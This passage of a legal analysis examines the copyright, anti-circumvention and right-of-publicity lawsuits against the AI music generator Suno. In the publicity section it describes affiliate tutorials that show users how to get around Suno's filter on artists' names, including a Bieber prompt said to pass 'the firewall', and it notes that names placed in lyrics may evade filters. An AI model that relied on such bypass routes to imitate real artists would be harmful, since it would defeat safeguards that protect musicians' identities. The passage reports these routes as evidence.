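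On 18 August he was deciding only whether the labels could add the claim, so he took their allegations as true. Two days later he relied on that ruling to let Justice's equivalent claim proceed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*. In New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein had already let Sony's circumvention claim against Udio proceed in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) explains that he allowed Udio to renew its argument on a fuller record. Neither judge has yet determined how the cipher works.

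A claim of this kind can fail because the court finds no circumvention. According to Sookman, another New York judge held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that crawling a website in violation of its robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay away, is not circumvention. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but a downloader has to defeat the rolling cipher if the labels have described it accurately.

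### Why circumvention may outlast fair use

Fair use is a defence to infringement, and circumvention is a separate wrong. The labels cite a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that fair use does not guarantee access to a work by the user's preferred technique. On this view, Suno could be liable for how it got the files even if a court found the training lawful. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno's lawyers have dismissed the claim as a "gambit" to get around fair use.

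The circumvention and infringement claims may be hard to separate, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful when it has no connection to infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically. Neither decision binds Saylor, and the appeals court above him has not interpreted the provision.

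Suno also pleads that the labels cannot sue under the statute because they are not "person[s] injured". The labels say that the circumvention harmed them by, among other things, making mass infringement possible. If a court finds that the copying was fair use, and so not infringement, the labels would need to rely on another injury, such as losing control over how people obtain their recordings.

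### Fair use, factor by factor

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on language models trained on books, and their rulings are the most obvious guides to how a court might treat Suno. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of harm to the market for their books.

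| Factor | The labels' argument | Suno's argument | Alsup and Chhabria on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Commercial, and the songs serve the same purpose as the recordings | Nobody hears the copies, which serve only to create new music | Both for the AI company |
| Nature of the work | Music is at the core of what copyright protects | Nobody owns a genre or style | Both for the authors |
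| Amount copied | Entire recordings | Courts have allowed the copying of entire works | Both for the AI company |
| Effect on the market | Lost licences and a flood of competing songs | Copyright does not protect labels from competition | Both for the AI company, for different reasons |

Suno's argument about the purpose of its copying depends on the idea of an intermediate copy, which the public never encounters and which serves only to produce something new and lawful. Google copied whole libraries to build a searchable index of books, and the games company Accolade copied Sega's code to make its own games for Sega's console. Both won, and Suno wrote in 2024 that no court had ever decided such a case the other way.

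On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. ROSS's users never saw the summaries, so the copies were what Suno calls intermediate, but the court held that the use was not fair. The court also distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). Suno can argue that its product transforms what it copies because it makes new songs, while ROSS's tool found existing court opinions. The labels can point out that ROSS, like Suno, used its copies to build a rival to the owner's product.

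On the question of purpose, the labels rely mainly on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, under which a commercial use that shares the original's purpose is unlikely to be fair without further justification. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, Alsup called the training in *Bartz* "spectacularly" transformative because the output did not resemble the books. Suno can make a similar argument, because the labels do not claim that its songs infringe their recordings. The labels' best answer to *Bartz* seems to be their argument that Suno's model ingested their recordings only to produce competing music. A language model trained on novels, by contrast, also answers questions and writes computer code.

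Alsup's ruling on the pirated library raises a further problem for Suno. The *Woulard v Suno Complaint* alleges that Suno "maintains a centralized library" of the music it copied. Dynamoi's *AI Fair Use Rulings Give Music Labels New Ammunition vs Suno* (2025) noted that Anthropic still faced a trial over piracy damages because of its library, even though it had won on training. A court that followed Alsup could likewise rule that Suno's training was fair use but that storing the downloads was not. The comparison isn't exact, because YouTube, unlike a pirate site, has official artist channels where the labels upload their own recordings. Chhabria also took a different approach from Alsup, judging Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training.

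### Market dilution

The labels say that Suno harms the market for their recordings by avoiding licence fees and by filling that market with competing songs. They can point to Suno's later deals with Warner and BMG as proof that companies will pay to train on music. But Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, because an owner has no right to charge for a use that is fair.

The second kind of harm is market dilution. Suppose a streaming service pays out $100 million a month in proportion to plays, and Universal's recordings account for 30% of plays. Universal receives $30 million. If AI songs then take 10% of plays, reducing everyone else's share proportionally, Universal's share falls to 27% and it loses $3 million a month, even if none of those songs copies a recording.

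Alsup gave this kind of harm no weight, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought dilution could often defeat fair use, but the authors suing in his case had not proved it. A critic in the National Law Review calls Chhabria's remarks dicta, comments that were not needed to decide the case and set no precedent, and adds that the Copyright Office itself called the theory "uncharted territory". Neither judge's ruling binds Saylor.

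Dilution may be easier to show for music than for books, because a generated song takes seconds to make and competes for the same royalties. According to PayAuthors, the labels' second suit cites a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of the service's daily new uploads in July 2026. But uploads are a poor measure of harm, because songs that nobody plays take almost nothing from the royalty pool. The labels need evidence about how much people listen to AI tracks, or about customers, such as advertisers, who would have licensed a track if they had not generated one.

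The labels also need to show that copying their own recordings caused the harm. Suno says it developed its newest models in partnership with the music industry, including Warner and BMG. If v6 draws as many listeners without Universal's and Sony's music, Suno can argue that AI-generated music would have flooded the market anyway. The labels reject that premise, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

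Suno's more basic objection is that copyright law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, so competition from lawful songs cannot count as harm. It likens the labels to the musicians' unions that tried to ban synthesisers in the 1960s and drum machines in the 1980s. The labels respond that a soundalike is especially unfair when its maker produced it by copying the recording it replaces. Saylor may therefore have to decide whether the fourth factor covers harm from songs that are themselves legal, as it would under Chhabria's reasoning but not under Alsup's.

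### Where the case stands

Suno's latest answer contains twelve defences besides fair use, the most ambitious of which is copyright misuse. Suno says that the major labels control well over 75% of the recordings Americans tend to listen to. It alleges, though only "on information and belief", that they have used this power to hold back AI companies, possibly by agreeing among themselves not to deal with them. If Suno proved misuse, the labels could not enforce the copyrights concerned until the misuse ended.

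Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, has been contentious. In April 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the labels search the files of Sony's Rob Stringer and Universal's Lucian Grainge, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*. The judge partly granted the labels' requests to widen the search of Suno's records, including by extending it back to January 2022. The wiki also reports that settlement talks stalled that month over fees and equity.

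Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that both sides expect to ask for summary judgment on fair use. Summary judgment lets a judge decide a claim without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025) gave the deadline for these motions as 14 August 2026. It is now 22 June 2027, ten months later, under an order of 30 October, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The same order set 20 November 2026 as the end of fact discovery on circumvention and 28 January 2027 as the due date for the first expert reports.

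Saylor preferred a second suit by the labels to enlarging the first because fact discovery in the first was nearly over and summary judgment was approaching, but he considered it the lesser of two unappealing options, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026). On 30 October Suno asked him to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first, a possibility he had raised in August. If he agrees, a decision about 560 recordings could largely determine the outcome for more than a hundred times as many. That decision is unlikely before the second half of 2027, because the other side must have time to respond to any motion filed in June.

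## The copyright claims over the songs Suno produces

Even if Judge Saylor rules that Suno's training was fair use, a song Suno generates could infringe someone's copyright. The labels do not claim that any Suno song does, although they filed sheet music comparing one with "Johnny B. Goode", as Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* recounts. The labels own recordings, and in the United States the owner of a recording cannot stop others from imitating it.

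### Section 114(b) and the soundalike

Copyright usually covers close imitation as well as literal copying. A novelist can infringe by retelling another writer's book scene by scene, even without copying a sentence. Congress chose a narrower rule for sound recordings. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner's rights do not extend to a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds "imitate or simulate" the original. Fixation means capturing sound in a lasting form. In 1976 a House committee explained that imitation would not infringe even if a performer deliberately tried to match another's performance as exactly as possible.

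Suppose Suno generates a ballad with new lyrics and a new melody, in a voice that Jason Isbell's fans mistake for his. The song contains no sound from his records, so section 114(b) bars any claim over the song by the owner of those recordings. The owner of his compositions has no claim over it either, because the words and tune are new. Isbell has no copyright in his voice, because copyright protects fixed works and a voice is not one. The only remaining copyright claim is over the copies Suno made in training.

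This reasoning assumes that the sounds are new. Suno told Judge Saylor in August 2025 that its system "exclusively generates new sounds, rather than stitching together samples". That fits the way such models normally work, but memorised passages are a harder case. If a model reproduces the sequence of tokens that represented a passage in training, the decoder will turn them back into almost the same sound. An MP3 file also stores a recording as numbers from which a player rebuilds an approximation, and nobody would call the result an independent fixation.

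A label could argue that a memorised passage is no different. Suno could reply that its model predicted the tokens one by one and never stored a file. The courts hearing the Suno cases have not decided between these positions. 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* describes a Suno song in which a voice like Jason Derulo's sings his name the way he does on his records. That song would be a good test, as would the CashMoneyAP audio signature. A listener may not be able to tell by ear alone whether the model rebuilt the original sound or imitated it.

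Uploads are a simpler exception because Suno lets users supply audio for it to work from, and a song that incorporates part of an uploaded recording would not consist "entirely" of other sounds. Suno says outside companies screen uploaded audio and lyrics for misuse, according to Henderson (2026) in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.

### When the song repeats a melody or lyric

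Section 114(b) does not apply to compositions. Someone who sings a protected tune in a different key, with a different band, has still copied it. The owner of the composition must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. To decide whether the similarity is substantial, courts ask whether an ordinary observer would conclude that the defendant took protected expression.

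Suno's admissions about its training data make actual copying easier to prove. Copying doesn't have to be intentional to infringe, so a model's lack of intent doesn't matter. In 1976 a federal court in New York held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", even though the judge accepted that Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously.

A more difficult issue is who did the copying. In their test with "Johnny B. Goode", the labels typed in Chuck Berry's lyrics, so the words in the resulting song are not evidence of what the model had learned. The melody is better evidence, because the labels had not supplied any notes. Who supplied the copied material could also affect liability. The Ninth Circuit treats a company as a direct infringer only if the company itself caused the copying, and supplying a system that a customer uses to copy is not enough. Suno could argue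 that a user who pastes in a famous lyric is the one who copied it. That argument is much weaker if the user asked only for a style and Suno's system supplied the lyric or the tune.

The labels' sheet music compares melody and rhythm, so it is better evidence for a publisher than for the labels.

### *Justice v. Suno*

Unlike the labels, Anthony Justice argued in his original complaint that Suno's songs were themselves infringing "derivative works". A derivative work is one based on an earlier work, and only the earlier work's copyright owner may authorise it. In August 2025, Suno asked Judge Saylor to dismiss Justice's claim (Suno, 2025).

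Suno mainly objected that Justice had not identified a single Suno song resembling any of the eight works he was suing over. It added that anyone can use its product, so Justice could easily have checked what it produced. Three federal judges in northern California had already required plaintiffs to allege that particular outputs were substantially similar to particular works, refusing to treat everything a model produces as a derivative of everything it trained on.

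Suno also relied on section 114(b). It argued that Justice was suing over recordings, so even if he had found a perfect soundalike, he would need to show that the song contained actual audio from one of them.

The plaintiffs in Justice's lawsuit amended their complaint in September, adding a third plaintiff, My Heartland Publishing, presumably to strengthen the claims over compositions. They also described about 100 Suno songs that they said copied or closely resembled existing music, but other people owned all of that music. Suno filed a new motion in October and argued again in November that the plaintiffs had not alleged any derivative copies of their own works.

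Saylor (2026) let the claim proceed on 20 August in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. He agreed that the plaintiffs must plausibly allege that a substantially similar song exists, but held that they need not produce it at this stage. He drew on the later history of one of the California cases, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which visual artists sued the maker of an image generator. The artists lost at first, then amended their complaint to include remarks by the company's chief executive, academic papers on the model's ability to reproduce training images, and pictures generated from prompts containing the artists' names. The judge in that case allowed the copyright claim to continue even though those pictures mimicked the artists' work without infringing it.

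Saylor reasoned in the same way from the 100 songs and from remarks by Suno's chief executive about replicating real artists. He found that if Suno's model had copied other people's songs, it was plausible that it had copied the plaintiffs' songs too. He was not persuaded by the argument that anyone can test the product. He wrote that whether the plaintiffs could generate an infringing song now is a separate issue from whether the system has ever generated one.

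Saylor's inference is generous to the plaintiffs. They described the copied songs as "classic catalog works", and models are more likely to memorise material that recurs in their training data. A hit from the 1950s may appear there hundreds of times, in reissues, compilations and covers, while an independent country singer's song may appear once. To win, the plaintiffs will need evidence about their own music, and Saylor left open whether they can find it. The most obvious place to look is Suno's records of what users have generated.

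The judge did not mention section 114(b) in his order. He did not need to, because the plaintiffs say they own compositions as well as recordings, and the claim could proceed on the compositions alone. Suno can therefore still argue that its songs cannot infringe a recording.

### The Presley and Eminem suits

Elvis Presley Enterprises and Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style, sued on 6 November 2026 through the same lawyers. Both suits concern compositions, so section 114(b) does not protect Suno against either. Hetzscholdt, who credits ChatGPT-6 with the analysis, sets out the works and claims in each complaint. Costa (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, and The Express Tribune (2026), in *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue AI music generator Suno*, name some of the songs.

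| | Presley suit | Eminem suit |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Elvis Presley Enterprises, Raleigh Music Publishing, other publishers, trusts and individuals | Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated |
| Compositions listed | 859 | 269 |
| Examples | "Can't Help Falling in Love", "Don't Be Cruel", "All Shook Up" | "Lose Yourself", "Without Me", "The Real Slim Shady" |
| Claims under the Copyright Act | Infringement, circumvention, removal of information identifying the owner | The same |
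| Identity claims | Tennessee's ELVIS Act and its common-law right of publicity | None |

The 859 compositions include both Presley songs and other music Raleigh controls, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again". Henderson reports that the plaintiffs have filed nearly 50 recorded examples of Suno songs that they say infringe their copyrights and Presley's likeness.

A Suno song can resemble a Presley song without infringing its copyright. The melody of "Can't Help Falling in Love" comes from "Plaisir d'amour", a French song of the 1780s that nobody owns, so the publishers can claim only what the writers added in 1961, such as the English lyrics. If a Suno song repeats just the opening phrase of the tune, the publishers may have no case. Their case would be much stronger if the song also repeated the words, provided that Suno's system, not the user, supplied them.

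Eight Mile Style expanded its case in late November, but accounts of the amendment differ. Klein describes the 108 additions as songs that Suno used for training. Zazoom Social News' *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026) describes them as 108 examples of Suno songs with lyrics or musical elements traceable to 26 protected works. The second description is more likely, because Klein also reports that the amount demanded did not change. US law sets statutory damages per work, so a publisher that had added 108 compositions would normally ask for more. If the Italian account is right, there are about four new examples per work, and the 26 works make up roughly a tenth of the publisher's 269 compositions. Repeated matches to the same song are harder to dismiss as chance, but they do not show that Suno's system reproduces the rest of the catalogue.

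The publisher accuses Suno of stealing Eminem's voice but brings no separate claim for it, and Klein interprets the voice as evidence of what went into the training data. It could be, because a model that imitates Eminem's delivery has probably trained on his recordings, and copying a recording of "Lose Yourself" also copies the composition. But Suno has already largely conceded that kind of copying, so the voice adds little to the publisher's case.

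The Presley suit includes separate claims over the singer's voice under the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, a 2024 Tennessee law that protects people against unauthorised use of their voices, including simulations. According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs accuse Suno of exploiting Presley's identity commercially, distributing simulations of his voice and offering a tool that can produce them. The last accusation may be the hardest to prove, because that part of the statute concerns technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice, and Suno's system generates music of every kind.

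The same recording can support both sets of claims. If one of the exhibits has a Presley-like voice singing the chorus of "Don't Be Cruel", the publisher has a claim over the words and melody, and Elvis Presley Enterprises has one over the voice.

The two claims rely on different evidence. To show that Suno imitates Presley, the plaintiffs describe the "warm velvety resonance" of his voice and the way his technique changed within a single song, Costa reports. They also say that as recently as October Suno produced an Elvis-like vocal from lyrics that contained his name. Putting a name in the lyrics may get around a filter designed for names in prompts. That would help the estate show how users obtain his voice, but not help a publisher prove that Suno copied a melody. Suno responds that its product exists to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name or likeness".

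The Presley rights holders had sued Anthropic a few weeks earlier for training its Claude models on 274 songs. Claude can reproduce lyrics but does not sing, and Costa describes the case against Suno as going further because it includes the imitation of Presley's voice.

### GEMA and Koda

GEMA's case in Munich also concerns compositions. When GEMA announced the suit in January 2025, it published Suno songs that it said largely matched the melody, harmony and rhythm of well-known works, including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". Its case combined these comparisons with an argument about training.

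GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that the Munich court found Suno in breach of US copyright law for training on GEMA members' songs in the United States, and of German law for storing and reproducing the songs in Europe. The first finding is surprising because a German court has ruled on American law before any American court has ruled on Suno's fair use defence. It implies that the judges did not consider the training fair use, at least for these songs. Judge Saylor does not have to follow the Munich judgment, which is not final.

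German law differs from US law mainly in its exceptions. Instead of a general fair use defence, the German copyright statute lists particular uses that need no permission, including copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In November 2025 the Munich court ruled for GEMA in a case over song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. It held that the text and data mining exception did not cover lyrics that could still be retrieved from the model. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for lyrics that appeared in response to simple prompts. In Germany, that reasoning would make it difficult for Suno to blame its users, but Suno can still make that argument in California.

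To judge similarity, a German court asks whether the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the creative elements of the earlier one, much as an American court asks whether the new work has taken protected expression. German law also protects record producers against copying of their recordings but not against imitation. A German publisher or label would therefore have no copyright claim over a soundalike with new words and a new melody. The result would be the same in the United States under section 114(b) and the ordinary rules on compositions.

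Koda's case is at an earlier stage. *Suno Sued Again* (Whittaker, 2025) reports that the Danish society filed it in the Copenhagen City Court in early November 2025, alleging that Suno had trained on works in its repertoire without permission. Denmark, like Germany, has no general fair use defence. Danish copyright law covers adaptations of a song but lets people make new and independent works that draw on existing ones, so Koda would also need to identify protected words or music in any Suno song it challenged.

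Denmark may eventually differ more sharply from the United States over voices. In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending its copyright act to protect performers and other people against realistic digital imitations. Section 114(b) of the US copyright act, by contrast, leaves imitation outside the copyright in a recording. The proposal would not help Koda, because Koda represents songwriters and publishers.

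### A repeated chorus, an imitated voice and a shared genre

Suppose a user asks Suno for an inspirational rap, and it returns new verses around the chorus of "Lose Yourself", performed by a woman over a different beat. Eight Mile Style would have a strong claim because the chorus is a distinctive part of the composition, and neither the new verses nor the change of singer would excuse Suno for taking it. Interscope, which released the original recording, would have no claim over Suno's song unless it contained sounds from that recording. Suno could not use its best fair use argument for training, that nobody hears the copies, because listeners would hear this one. If the user had pasted in the chorus lyrics, Suno could argue that the user was responsible for the words.

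Suppose Suno generates a new song about a night train, with an original tune, in a voice that listeners take for Presley's. The publishers have no claim because the song uses none of their words or music. Section 114(b) rules out a claim by the owner of Presley's recordings, however accurate the imitation. Only his estate could object to the voice, and it would have to rely on Tennessee's identity laws.

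A song that only shares a genre with another is usually free of copyright claims too. Reuters' *Music labels' AI lawsuits create new copyright puzzle for US courts* (2024) describes how reporters asked Udio for an Americana song in the style of the singer Tift Merritt. Udio produced "Holy Grounds", a ballad about driving old backroads. Merritt's best-known song on Spotify, "Traveling Alone", is a ballad about solitude and the open road. Copyright does not cover that shared subject or the idea of setting it to a slow country tune.

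The boundary between a style and a composition is less clear in California than this example suggests. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's verdict that "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". A dissenting judge thought the decision allowed Gaye's family to copyright a musical style. Two years later the full court ruled for Led Zeppelin in a case about "Stairway to Heaven" and stressed that anyone may use common musical building blocks, such as a descending chromatic scale. The later ruling favours Suno, but the Presley and Eminem publishers can still argue that a Suno song combines ordinary elements in the same distinctive way as one of theirs.

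## The right of publicity claims

A Suno song with new words and a new tune can still call a particular musician to mind, but the musician can't sue over that resemblance under copyright law. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs argue that they can sue under state publicity law. Mehta, in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians’ Identities*, calls their theory ambitious because a court would have to accept that a model can use a musician's identity commercially without a photograph, a direct voice clone or an exact recording.

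### The two alleged acts

In the *Class Action Complaint* of August 2026, the plaintiffs accuse Suno of two acts and say either is enough for liability. The first is selling a product that responds to musicians' names. A user types "Guy Forsyth" and receives a blues song, a description of its style and a picture of a smoky room. The plaintiffs say this package exploits Forsyth's identity even if the song falls well short of his playing.

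The second alleged act is extraction, the storing of each musician's identifying features in the model during training. On this theory, Suno uses Forsyth's identity whenever the model generates music, even if the user doesn't type his name.

Neither act depends on a copied recording, and the plaintiffs write that "no claim in this Complaint" requires them to show one.

Apart from the Illinois biometric claim, the plaintiffs rely more on names than on voices. They describe California law as protecting "name, likeness, and persona", leaving out voice. New York's statute lists voice, but the plaintiffs accuse Suno only of using musicians' "names and likenesses" under it. With few exceptions, they also define their proposed classes as musicians whose names Suno accepts or has accepted as prompts. The earlier *Woulard v Suno Complaint*, by contrast, expressly accuses Suno of misusing artists'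 voices under the Illinois publicity statute.

Relying on names has two practical advantages. It covers Calle, a saxophonist, whom a claim limited to singing would exclude. It also suits a class action, which works best when the court can answer the main questions for everyone at once. Comparing thousands of singers with thousands of Suno songs would require a separate inquiry for each singer, whereas anyone can type a list of names into a prompt box.

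But a prompt box accepts almost any words. If a folk singer were called Rose Hill, Suno might respond to her name with a song about roses on a hill. She would belong to the class because Suno accepted her name, even though the song had nothing to do with her. The plaintiffs call the class "self-defining", reasoning that if a name triggers features specific to a performer, Suno has itself shown that the performer's identity is valuable. That reasoning works for Buddy Guy but not for Rose Hill, and separating the two would require the individual inquiries that the definition seems designed to avoid.

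The November amended complaint does not seem to shift the emphasis towards voices. Houghton reports two examples from Suno's v6 model, both about names and instruments. The name "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk led by an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced salsa with trombones and lyrics that included Colón's name, with its accent mark. The new plaintiffs include Carl Craig, a techno producer who is not known for singing.

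The v6 examples may help one of the two theories and weaken the other. Suno says it built v6 from scratch using only licensed music. If that is true, and the licences did not cover Nicolay's recordings, the model cannot have learned his playing from them. Suno would still be selling a product that responds to his name, but the model would have learned about him from another source, perhaps text about him.

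### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Under the Illinois Right of Publicity Act, a plaintiff must show that the defendant appropriated the plaintiff's identity for a commercial purpose without written consent. The Act defines identity as any attribute that identifies the person to "an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener", such as a name or voice. It defines a commercial purpose as the "public use or holding out" of that identity in connection with sales, advertising or fundraising.

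Under California's common-law (court-made) right of publicity, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", without consent, and that this caused an injury. Under New York's Civil Rights Law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice within New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent.

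The plaintiffs say that Pennsylvania, Washington, New Jersey, Michigan, Hawaii and Puerto Rico have essentially the same requirements as Illinois and California, so the same evidence would establish liability in all of them. They accept that New York, Massachusetts, Georgia, Florida, Ohio, Texas and Tennessee may need separate treatment. For those states, they ask the court, as a fallback, to decide only the common questions, such as whether Suno extracted identifying features, and to leave the rest for later proceedings.

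All four original plaintiffs live in the second group of states. Adding residents of Illinois and California in November answered Suno's objection about standing and also brought in plaintiffs whose own claims face fewer requirements.

The table below compares eight of these laws. It relies mainly on the plaintiffs' description of them, which Suno may dispute.

| Law | Does imitating a voice count? | Must the identity already have commercial value? | Must the use promote something? |
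|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Yes, the statute covers simulated voices | Only under the common law | Not for every kind of claim |
| Georgia | Unclear; the plaintiffs cite only name and likeness | Not listed as a requirement | No, but the aim must be financial gain |
| Texas | Unclear for living people; the statute on voices covers the dead | Yes | No |
| Florida | Unclear; the statute lists name and likeness | Not listed as a requirement | Yes, directly |
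| Ohio | Unclear; the statute protects a "persona" | Yes | No, any commercial purpose is enough |
| Pennsylvania | Yes, if the imitation is "substantially similar" | Yes, on the statute's wording | No, any commercial purpose is enough |
| Massachusetts | Probably not; the statute lists name, portrait and picture | Not listed as a requirement | No, use in trade is enough |
| Puerto Rico | Probably; the statute covers any identifying representation | No | No, use in trade is enough |

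The laws in the plaintiffs' first group are less uniform than they suggest. They write that none of these laws requires an identity to have commercial value already, but the Pennsylvania statute they quote protects someone whose name or likeness "has commercial value". Hawaii's statute gives the right to every individual but also defines a "personality" as someone whose name or other attributes have commercial value. The Chicks would easily meet such a requirement, but it could defeat the claim of a session player known mainly to people who read liner notes, whom the plaintiffs specifically want to include.

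Florida's requirement is a problem for Calle, who lives there. In 2005 the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's statute did not apply to *The Perfect Storm*, a film about real fishermen, because a film does not directly promote a product or service. A Latin jazz track that Suno generates for one customer does not obviously promote anything either. Calle probably needs evidence that Suno used his name or likeness to advertise.

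### Whether Suno uses a name that a customer types

Suno can argue that its customers use the names and that it tries to stop them. Henderson reports that, after the Presley suit, the company stated, "We do not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs". The plaintiffs respond that Suno built the capability before any customer used it. They accept that a streaming service may use Isbell's name to help listeners find his records, but argue that Suno uses the name to produce something he did not make.

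In some of the demonstrations, Suno's system also used the musician's name as the song's title. It gave the title "Guy Forsyth" to the song it made from Forsyth's name, and did the same for Calle and for the alternative country musician Jon Langford. A downloadable song called "Guy Forsyth" is a product with his name on it, which makes it more like an unlicensed T-shirt than a search result. The song made from Isbell's name was called "Paper Bell", so Forsyth and Calle may have a simpler claim on this point than Isbell, for whom the case is named.

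Illinois also requires the use to be public for the songs to support a claim. Suno initially delivers each song to one person, but it provides a link for sharing the song and lets paying customers release it commercially. A court could find that enough, at least for songs that users share.

The commercial purpose is visible on Suno's free plan. A user on that plan who typed "buddy guy" received two full songs from the older v4.5 model and two previews from v5.5. The user had to subscribe to hear the v5.5 songs in full. In *Lukis v. Whitepages* (2020), a federal judge in Chicago let a claim under the Illinois statute proceed against a website that displayed free previews of people's personal details to sell subscriptions. Suno's previews similarly offer part of a result to sell access to the rest.

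The comparison is limited because Whitepages displayed information about the plaintiff herself, whereas Suno's preview contains new music, and Suno can argue that subscribers pay for the music regardless of the name. The plaintiffs have not produced figures on how many customers type a name before subscribing. Suno's prompt and billing records could show whether names help sell its product or such customers are rare.

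### Whether training uses an identity

The extraction theory has a more basic problem, because nobody outside Suno hears anything during training. The plaintiffs answer that Suno publicly uses the musicians' identities each time the model generates a song, since its ability to make music is based on those identities. Taken literally, this means that when Suno generates a polka, it uses the identity of Buddy Guy, Isbell and everyone else in the training data. But Illinois protects attributes that identify a person to an ordinary listener, and no listener would recognise Guy in the polka.

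New York also requires that the use occur within the state. The plaintiffs say that Suno directed the training from Massachusetts and did much of it there, which helps them sue in Massachusetts but makes it difficult to argue that the training was a use within New York. They can point to New York customers who receive songs, but the claim would then rest on what the product does rather than on the training.

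California's common law suits the extraction theory better. It does not expressly require a public use or a commercial advantage to the defendant. If Suno's engineers had used recordings of a California singer to teach the model her phrasing, she could argue that Suno gained an advantage from her identity even if no user ever typed her name. She would still have to prove an injury. The plaintiffs list lost licensing and endorsement opportunities, dilution of their identities' value, and loss of control. A lost training fee would fit this theory better than a lost endorsement, but the court would first have to accept that the right covers training.

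She would also have to prove that the model had learned something distinctive about her. The demonstrations cannot prove that by themselves, so the extraction claim depends much more on discovery than the name-prompt claim does. The plaintiffs seem to recognise this in how they define their classes. A class based on extraction alone could include every recognisable musician in the training data, but most of their classes include only musicians whose names work as prompts.

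A writer in the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review asked Suno for a lo-fi dancehall beat with lyrics about heartbreak in a club. One of the four results had a male voice singing in Jamaican Patois, and the writer warned that Suno could face claims for appropriating voices. But the prompt named nobody, which makes a plaintiff much harder to identify. Unless a singer or his fans recognised the voice, there would be no obvious person to bring the claim.

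### Tutorials, investors and advertising

The plaintiffs also try to show that Suno uses musicians' identities in advertising, a use that all these laws cover. Their best evidence is YouTube tutorials by people who earn a commission when viewers subscribe to Suno.

In a February 2026 video, Jamie Aplin teaches viewers how to "get around" the ban on artists' names and still produce a similar sound. Aplin says in the video that Suno got in touch and offered an affiliate link. Another affiliate, Tim Makes Media, showed in November 2025 how to create a reusable voice like Justin Bieber's. The prompt was for "Justin Bieber's tone and phrasing", and the presenter suggested it had perhaps "made it through the firewall". The plaintiffs say part of the result sounds identifiably like Bieber.

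The Bieber tutorial resembles ordinary advertising more than any private prompt does, because it names Bieber, demonstrates an imitation of his voice and sends viewers to a subscription page. If Suno had made the video, Bieber would have a strong argument that the company used his identity to promote its service.

Suno did not make the content, however, so the plaintiffs have to connect the company to it. They cite the terms of the Suno Spark Program, under which Suno pays people to post about its products, reviews their posts before publication and can order changes. Those terms show that Suno can control paid promoters. But the version they cite took effect on 30 July 2026, after both tutorials appeared, and the plaintiffs do not allege that either presenter belonged to the programme. An affiliate link may show that Suno benefited from a video, but not that Suno approved it.

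Another weakness of the tutorials as support for Isbell's claim is that the plaintiffs do not say any of them imitates him, Lowery, Forsyth or Calle. Evidence that an affiliate used Bieber's name to promote Suno supports a claim by Bieber, but it doesn't establish that anyone used Isbell's name that way. To make up for this, the plaintiffs argue that Suno advertised all of their identities when it publicised having trained on essentially all the good-quality music on the open internet. That argument is weak because a statement about all music doesn't identify anyone in particular.

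The plaintiffs' allegation about fundraising is also weak. Illinois treats fundraising as a commercial purpose, and the plaintiffs believe that Suno demonstrated prompts containing musicians' names to investors. They offer no example, but infer it because technology companies routinely demonstrate their products when seeking money. The claim would be much stronger if discovery produced a slide or recording showing Suno's staff typing "Jason Isbell" for an investor.

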